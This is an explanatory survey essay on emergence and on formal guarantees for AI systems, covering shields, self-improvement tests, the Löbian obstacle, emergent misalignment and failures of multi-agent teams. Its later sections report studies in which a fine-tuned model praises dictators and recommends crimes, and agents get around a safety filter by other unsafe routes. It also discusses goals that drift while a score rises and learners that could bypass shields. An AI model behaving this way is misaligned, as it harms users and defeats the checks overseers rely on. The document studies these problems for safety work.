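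Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires that the behaviour can be found only by simulation, so only some of a flock's behaviour qualifies. In the basic flocking model, any two birds influence each other equally, so the flock's average velocity never changes. The final velocity is not weakly emergent, because it can be calculated by averaging the starting velocities. The theorem also guarantees that the birds will settle into a formation, but there is no comparably simple formula for its shape, and in general people have to run the model to find it.

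Model checking is a form of proof, but it examines every reachable state, which is close to simulating every possible run. If nobody knows a shorter argument for a property verified this way, the property can be both proved and, for practical purposes, weakly emergent.

Dijkstra's ring is not complex in Loosemore's sense, because people can derive its global behaviour from its local rules. But for more than a year, as far as Dijkstra knew, it was an open question whether any such system could exist, and someone might reasonably have guessed that its behaviour could never be derived. Loosemore believed that when people can't derive a system's global behaviour from its local rules, in most cases they never will. He may be right about systems picked at random, but Dijkstra could keep changing his rules until he found some whose behaviour he could prove.

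## Keeping a constraint while a system learns or rewrites itself

An invariant always holds because every step the system can take preserves it, but learning can change those steps. If designers prove that a program never heats a boiler above 80 degrees, and the program then learns a new rule for switching the heater on, the proof remains valid only for the old program.

Designers can check each change before the system adopts it, or they can filter the system's actions while it learns freely. If the system will redesign itself completely, they may also want it to prove that its successors will keep the constraint.

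### Gordon's adaptive agents

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) looked for kinds of learning that cannot break an already proved property. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon thought that law was too general to check and that designers would have to replace it with testable properties such as "Never delete a user's file".

In her main example, a rover on another planet collects samples and delivers them to a second rover. The second rover delivers them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Each machine has a plan with a few states, a list of the actions it can take in each state, and rules for moving between states. A model checker confirmed two properties of the three plans together:

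- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- If the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proved that the properties don't need rechecking, because deleting an action can only remove possible runs. If every run had a property before, every remaining run still has it. But the learner must make sure that some runs remain, because a plan with no runs satisfies every property.

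She proved similar results for other changes to a single plan:

| Change | Forbidden actions stay impossible | Required responses still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a connection between states | always | always |
| Redirect an action along an existing connection, or make the agent stay where it is | always | not always |
| Add an action or a connection | not always | not always |

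Redirecting an action can't make a forbidden action possible, because it doesn't let the agent reach any new state. But it may leave the agent cycling through the same states without ever producing the required response.

When several agents change their plans separately, removals are the only changes that remain safe. In the original plans, the lander can switch from transmitting to receiving in the same step as the second rover switches to delivering. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. This adds nothing to the lander's plan, but the second rover can now deliver while the lander transmits, which the designers wanted to prevent.

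For changes that might break a property, Gordon devised quick checks that cover only what the change affects. If a plan gains one new action on an existing connection, for example, it is enough to check whether that action is forbidden. She tested this on three randomly generated plans with 45 states each, which together have 91,125 joint states. A full check for forbidden actions took about 0.2 seconds, and the quick check took about two millionths of a second. For required responses, the full check took 48 minutes on average and the quick one took six millionths of a second, which is about half a billion times faster.

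That comparison overstates the quick check's advantage, because the full check also listed every violation, more than 12,000 on average, while the quick one gave a single verdict. For random changes to one agent's plan, the quick check for required responses was only about eight times faster. It also rejects some harmless changes, and half of its verdicts on the 45-state plans were false alarms. But it never approves a harmful change, and an agent that can check a change in microseconds has time to discard many good ones.

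Gordon's guarantee lasts through any number of changes, provided each one belongs to a safe class or passes a check. It assumes that the plans are finite and that the agents take turns changing them. The method does not handle properties with deadlines or plans that involve chance. It also constrains only actions, and the plans don't specify how an agent chooses among its available actions, so the agent's goals could change completely without affecting the proof.

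### Filtering a learner's actions

Many learning systems have no plan small enough to check in this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed a verified filter, called a shield, between the learner and its surroundings rather than trying to verify the learner. In one version, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

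To build a shield, a computer first looks for a safe set of states that meets two conditions:

1. No state in the set violates the specification.
2. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system in the set, whatever the surroundings do next.

The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the safe set. If the system starts in that set, staying there is an invariant, no matter how the learner changes.

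Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone in a south-westerly wind. In a simplified version, the drone can fly only north (N) or east (E), one cell at a time, and the wind may push it north-east instead. A building fills three cells of column 4. The grid shows which moves the shield allows in each cell:

```
          column 1   column 2   column 3   column 4
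row 4       N, E       N, E       N, E       N, E
row 3       N, E       N, E       N          building
row 2       N, E       N          danger     building
row 1       N          danger     danger     building
```

From row 1 of column 3, the drone hits the building if it flies east, and the wind may push it into the building if it flies north. The same is true of the cell above. The computer marks both cells as dangerous, then looks for cells from which the wind can force the drone into a dangerous one. It finds row 1 of column 2, where the wind can push the drone into row 2 of column 3 whichever way it tries to fly, and then finds no more. The shield therefore stops the drone from flying east out of the bottom-left cell, although the building is three columns away.

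The proof depends on the model of the wind. In row 3 of column 3, the shield allows the drone to fly north because the model contains no gust that would push it due east. If such a gust comes, the drone hits the building even though every step of the proof was correct. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of success requires a shield to work only in surroundings that behave as the model allows.

The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues also built a shield for a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The learner had to learn how energy use depended on the water level, but the shield needed only the tank's capacity, the limits on the flow and the rule that the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres can enter each second, so the shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more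 than 93 litres.

In a driving simulation, an unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Shields can also slow learning, according to Könighofer and colleagues. They add that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

A shield constrains a learner's actions, not its goals. A learner that gets full credit whenever the shield corrects it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. The guarantee also assumes that the learner cannot alter or bypass the shield.

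Sometimes no action is completely safe, and designers have to accept a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps, choosing each time between a harmless action and one with a 10 percent chance of disaster. The designers want to keep the total risk at or below 10 percent. Their shield judges each action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so it allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a 34 percent chance of disaster.

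### Risks that add up over many rewrites

Wilson worried that the same kind of arithmetic would undermine probabilistic guarantees about systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the system's goals, given that all the earlier ones did. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that its goals are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. After 10,000, it is about 0.005 percent.

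The outcome is much better if the risk shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the chance that rewrite number k fails is at most

```
0.05 / (k × (k + 1))
```

This allows a 2.5 percent chance of failure for the first rewrite, 0.83 percent for the second, 0.42 percent for the third and so on. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), most of the terms cancel in the sum, and the first n allowances add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n+1)). The chance that at least one rewrite fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5 percent even if the rewriting never ends. The failures do not have to be independent.

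Shrinking the risk towards zero is not enough to preserve the goals. If the chance of failure at the kth rewrite is 0.05/k, the sum of these chances grows without limit, and the goals have only about a 49 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the faster schedule in a practical procedure. A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical test. Before each test, the system freezes the proposed new version and sets aside that test's share of the 5 percent. It then compares the new version with the current one on fresh examples and adopts the new version only if it passes.

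Less careful testing easily leads to mistakes. In one simulation, a system adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5 percent of the 40-round runs, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

Later tests have to be stricter, but the number of examples they need grows slowly. According to a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 59,000 examples are enough for an improvement of two percentage points to have a 90 percent chance of passing the first test, and about 158,000 are enough for the thousandth.

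The procedure guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95 percent, every change the system adopts will improve its average score. This guarantee assumes that the scoring method stays fixed and that the system cannot rewrite the test or the record of how much risk it has used. The procedure constrains the system's goals only as far as the score measures them, so the goals could drift while the score kept rising if the test examples did not reveal the difference.

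### The price of a strict test

A test that almost never accepts a bad change may also reject nearly all the good ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculated how severe this can be for a classifier, which judges each change by measurable features that safe and unsafe changes partly share. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. That is 3.75 above the centre of the safe curve, so only about 87 safe changes in a million pass.

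Scrivens proved that, under schedules like the faster one above, such a classifier will accept only a limited number of improvements on average, however long the system runs. But a verifier that requires a proof of safety can reject every unsafe change and still accept a steady share of safe ones. For example, if a system is proven safe as long as its settings move less than a certain distance from their starting point, the verifier can accept any change that keeps them within that distance. Moving the settings further requires a similar proof for a new starting point.

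Wu and colleagues' test can also avoid the limit, because it can use more examples as the permitted risk shrinks. More examples make it easier to tell a real improvement of a given size from a false one, whereas Scrivens's two curves stay the same distance apart.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) controls the rate of mistaken acceptances instead of guarding against even one, because the stricter requirement can block useful updates. If 5 percent of accepted updates are mistakes, a system that accepts 1,000 updates will accept about 50 mistaken ones. That may be tolerable when a mistake slightly reduces accuracy, but a single mistake about the system's goals could affect every later decision.

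*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, for unrestricted programs, no test that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other change, even with unlimited evidence. Choosing at random or hiding the test from the system does not help. As with Rice's theorem, designers can avoid the problem by rejecting some good changes. They can also limit the running time and the number of proposals, which makes a perfect test possible, but only for the score the system achieves within those limits.

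### The Löbian obstacle

A system that redesigns itself completely may also replace its own tests, and it then needs a reason to trust the replacement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they considered a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating its successor will achieve a goal g.

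An agent can't work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do. It would therefore like to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action achieves g.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will achieve g.

If both agents use the same proof system, T, then line 2 requires T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can prove this for a given X only if it can already prove X. So if T could prove it for every X, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

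The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then X." Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X". The argument then runs as follows:

- Suppose T proves S. T then proves "if T proves S, then X", because that is what S says. T can also check its own proof of S, so it proves "T proves S". Together these give a proof of X in T, and by the assumption, X follows.
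- T can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then X". That is S, so T has proved S.
- T can check that proof too, so it proves "T proves S", and therefore X.

According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), the result means that a proof system can trust itself about a question only if it already has the answer.

The obstacle only prevents an agent from relying on the general principle that its successor's proofs are correct. It does not show that the successor is dangerous, and the agent could still read the successor's code and prove that it never sets a motor's speed above 10.

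### Partial solutions

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, which the first agent can prove reliable. But each generation then has to use a weaker system than the one before. If the first agent starts with a hundred levels of strength, there can be at most a hundred generations of successors.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Shields and the protected test of Wu and colleagues are similar because their guarantees come from a part of the system that stays the same. The drawback is that the machine can never improve that part by itself.

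Other solutions give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The program comes to treat its later probabilities as reliable. Roughly, if it learned that it would assign a statement a high probability next year, it would already assign it a high probability now.

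Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the program never treats its later beliefs as certain to be true. But the result holds only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and the program is far too slow to use. The result also concerns only beliefs, so it does not ensure that a successor will have the same goals.

Newer proposals also require less than full trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. Avoiding the inconsistency is still far from proving that a redesigned machine will pursue the same goal.

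*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers replacing proofs with estimates that new arguments can revise. It suggests that a program could plausibly trust its own estimates, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them.

A full solution would constrain goals as well as actions, if someone could state the goal exactly. It would also apply only to agents that prove things before they act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A system that learns this way can build a successor without meeting the Löbian obstacle, because it does not try to prove that the successor will achieve the goal.

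## Trained neural networks and groups of AI agents

Designers of today's strongest AI systems do not specify how the systems should carry out most tasks. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers write the calculation and a training procedure that adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token more probable. They find out what the network can do by testing it after training.

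Wilson conceded in 2005 that someone might build AI by emergence, given enough brute force, and this is close to what happened. No single parameter can add two numbers or write a program, so these abilities belong to the network as a whole. The local rules are fully known, since anyone who has the parameters can calculate the network's output for a given input. But nobody can tell from the parameters how the network will respond to all untried inputs.

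### The dispute over emergent abilities

Larger language models predict text better, and the improvement follows a smooth curve. Researchers argued for several years about whether particular abilities improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

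Experts have sometimes misjudged what scaling up a model would do. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. A later model, PaLM, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the changes they had suggested. Dangerous abilities could also appear unexpectedly as models are scaled up.

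In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^10:

| Chance that each token is correct | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
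|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while whole-answer accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each token right 60 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of answering none of 100 questions correctly, and that score would make it look completely incapable.

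Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

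Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they did not think this fully explained the jumps. The smooth curve is useful to forecasters if they thought to measure the ability in advance. The jump still matters, for example, to someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer, because one wrong step in the sequence may ruin the attempt.

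Chance also plays a larger part than either side had recognized. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing the random starting values each time. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add longer numbers than they had seen in training and others mostly unable to. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

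Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found part of the mechanism behind emergent abilities. They examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run and earlier on average in larger models. The researchers then tested the role of attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the network draws on at each point. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump in ability and imposed them on the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability without further training.

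Two models with the same design and training data can have different abilities, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat the safety tests.

### Whether the abilities deserve the name

Krakauer and his co-authors object to calling an ability emergent just because it is sudden or surprising. They want evidence of coarse-grained variables inside the network that predict its behaviour without reference to individual parameters, just as physicists model flowing water without tracking individual molecules.

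Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish fluids from systems that learn. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so the complexity of a flow comes from their interaction. A language model absorbs a vast amount of knowledge from its training text, and training adjusts every parameter separately. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the network, they see little reason to call the ability emergent.

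One of Krakauer and colleagues' better candidates for emergence is a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had given it one. But another study concluded that this representation was a large "bag of heuristics" rather than a compact model, so Krakauer and colleagues left open whether the network shows emergence.

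Their standard is stricter than the ordinary definition of emergence, but more useful for proofs. The network's skill at Othello meets the ordinary definition. If a few internal variables also faithfully track what a network does, people can reason about those variables instead of billions of parameters, just as Israeli and Goldenfeld reasoned about blocks of cells instead of individual cells.

### Narrow training with broad effects

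Developers often adapt a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

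In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. For every field tested, fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Subtly incorrect answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously incorrect ones.

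They also produced misalignment by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A numerical reward carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find the source of the misalignment, researchers broke the network's internal activity down into many features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

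Later work supports this explanation:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.
- Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.
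- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, replaced the output of five attention heads in each of three misaligned models with output from the original model. Misalignment fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in a model trained on risky financial advice, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in one trained on bad medical advice.

On this account, the model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones. This explanation predicts which changes to the network will help, so it avoids Yudkowsky's complaint that "emergent" explains nothing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the original model's internal activity on a question to predict how aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explores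 whether the spread of misalignment is really "emergent" from the original model's perspective.

Nadaf's results warrant caution because his intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it may have worked by preventing the model from learning what it was trained on. The control that had defined the effect, insecure code framed as educational, also did not work on his smaller model. In his own fine-tuning runs, that version produced misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for insecure code without the framing.

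Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found in their own experiments that quick recoveries mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured misalignment rates can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

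Developers cannot limit what a model does on other tasks by checking it on the task it was fine-tuned for. Broader tests help but cannot prove that misalignment is absent. Nadaf found no misaligned answers across 83 groups of test questions. If these were a random sample, up to 3.5 percent of similar groups could still produce misaligned answers, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Proving what a network does near one input

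People can also prove things about trained networks directly. The best-developed method shows that small changes to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels in a photograph, cannot change the network's verdict. A tiny network with two inputs is enough to show how this works:

```
a = max(0, x + y)
b = max(0, x − y)
output = 2a − b
```

Suppose a positive output means "stop sign". At x = 1 and y = 0, the output is 1. If each input varies by up to 0.1, a and b both stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The output is then at least 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, which still means "stop sign", for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

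If each input can vary by up to 0.2, a and b lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the method guarantees only that the output is at least −0.2. The proof fails even though the output never falls below 0.2, because the method allows for a = 0.6 and b = 1.4 at the same time, which no pair of inputs produces. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer. Better methods track how a and b are related or split the inputs into smaller ranges, but the number of ranges can grow enormously.

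In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 internal units. By 2022, an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than a thousand times as many. Besides being larger, language models are harder to write specifications for. An image classifier can be required to give the same answer when the pixels change slightly, but changing one word in a request to a language model may rightly change the answer. Even for images, a proof that the answer is stable does not show that it is correct.

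### Understanding that makes a proof shorter

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used knowledge of how a network works internally to prove how accurate it is. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number in a list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

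The researchers found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and that the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight. They could then calculate the most that the smaller numbers could distort the output. One such proof doesn't consider every list separately, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values rather than the fourth power.

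The researchers tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for 151 trained models. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of it gave a tighter bound. But shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network really had. Much of this gap came from small irregularities in the parameters that the researchers could not explain. They had to assume the worst about each one, and these assumptions added up. The problem is likely to be much worse in a large network, where many more irregularities can build up.

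The result is encouraging because understanding a mechanism and proving something about it turned out to be closely connected. An explanation of a network that sounds convincing but leaves out something important will give a poor bound. However, most of what people want from a language model lacks an exact specification such as "pick the largest number".

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a broader programme in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

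1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of harm. The programme does not require anyone to understand the AI completely. For example, an opaque network could propose a schedule for a power grid, and a separate checker could reject any schedule without a valid proof that no line will overload.

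Critics think the world model and the specification are the hard parts. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that most of the worrying threats from AI involve physical systems too complex to model accurately. Guaranteeing that a new molecule harms nobody, for example, would require a reliable model of every human body it might enter. Goertzel and Pitt raised similar objections in 2012.

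Supporters can answer that a world model does not have to predict everything. If it allows for every voltage that could occur on a power grid, a proof based on it holds whichever one occurs. This is a good answer for grids, because engineers know the relevant quantities and can measure them. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a comparable list of what its words might lead them to do.

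AI can help write specifications, but the results so far have been poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### What cheaper proofs change

Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, so for a long time only the most critical software was worth the effort. Anthropic's October 2026 report on 123 software libraries suggests that this is changing quickly. In some cases, Claude repaired bugs in a library before writing the proof.

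A small conventional program checks every step of Claude's proofs and rejects any that are invalid, however persuasive they look, so people can rely on the accepted proofs without trusting Claude. A neural network whose own behaviour nobody can verify can therefore produce guarantees about other software, which is a large practical gain.

The specifications were easier to obtain than they would be for most questions about AI. A typical one was that a test program never crashes with a memory error, which is a sensible requirement for almost any library. Proving that a library for reading medical images displays the right image would first require a definition of "right". The proofs also cover only the libraries, so they don't limit what Claude itself will do.

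But the same methods could strengthen the software around a network, such as the program that controls which files the network can open. The AI might still persuade an employee to send it a copy of a file that the program withholds.

### Agents that follow their own rules and fail together

An AI agent is usually a language model that can act, for example by running programs or sending messages. Developers increasingly combine agents into teams. A large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a team can have emergent properties both within each network and between the agents.

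*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) defines emergence between agents as a gap between specifications, which occurs when every agent meets its own specification but the system fails to do what its designers intended. The agents in the paper were much simpler than language models and moved around a grid.

In one task, two agents had to collect coins, and each headed for the nearest coin. One agent was equally far from two coins and chose the one the other agent would reach first. It then followed the other agent from coin to coin without collecting any, and the task took 20 steps. In another task, two agents needed to pass through the same doorway in opposite directions. They arrived together and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps.

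The researchers got the agents through the doorway by making one of them take a detour. With the detour, agents trained by reinforcement learning finished in 13 steps on average. The detour works because it breaks the tie, but a delay to the other agent could restore it. A rule that lets only one agent at a time claim the doorway would support a proof that they never block each other there. To guarantee that both get through, the designers would also have to ensure that each agent eventually gets a turn and leaves the doorway.

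Language-model agents show a similar gap on realistic work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

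The program could not meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weakest models.

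A developer could not have predicted this from another task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Much of the sepsis result came from agents keeping to their own part of the job. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the missed cases and tried to fix them, so these three behaviours explained about 84 percent of the gap. This estimate needs some caution because another AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts and knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

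Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. This raised the average score to 32 points above the ordinary team's.

### Agents with different users

Srinivasan and colleagues gave all the agents a shared goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the study's four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in the teams shown could message one another.

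| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the computing task, agents participated less as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Adding an agent to direct the others helped at every team size.

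More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange direct messages succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for teams that could, although both could read shared patient notes. The gap disappeared when the researchers told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95 percent of the time.

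The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings, such as a shared food order in which one person had asked for only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it received the message in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Letting only a lead agent place orders made almost no difference. The researchers then changed the ordering software so that no agent could place an order while it had unread messages. When they reran Opus 5 cases that had failed, 73 percent succeeded with this change, compared with 46 percent without it.

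The rule that no order goes through while the agent placing it has unread messages is a good candidate for a proof, since it concerns a few lines of ordinary software and can hold whatever the agents do. But 27 percent of the reruns still failed, because an agent can ignore a request even when the software guarantees its delivery.

Filters that block unsafe actions have a similar weakness. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. A shield built from a complete model of the task would block those alternatives too, but nobody has such a model for most of the work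 people give to language-model agents.
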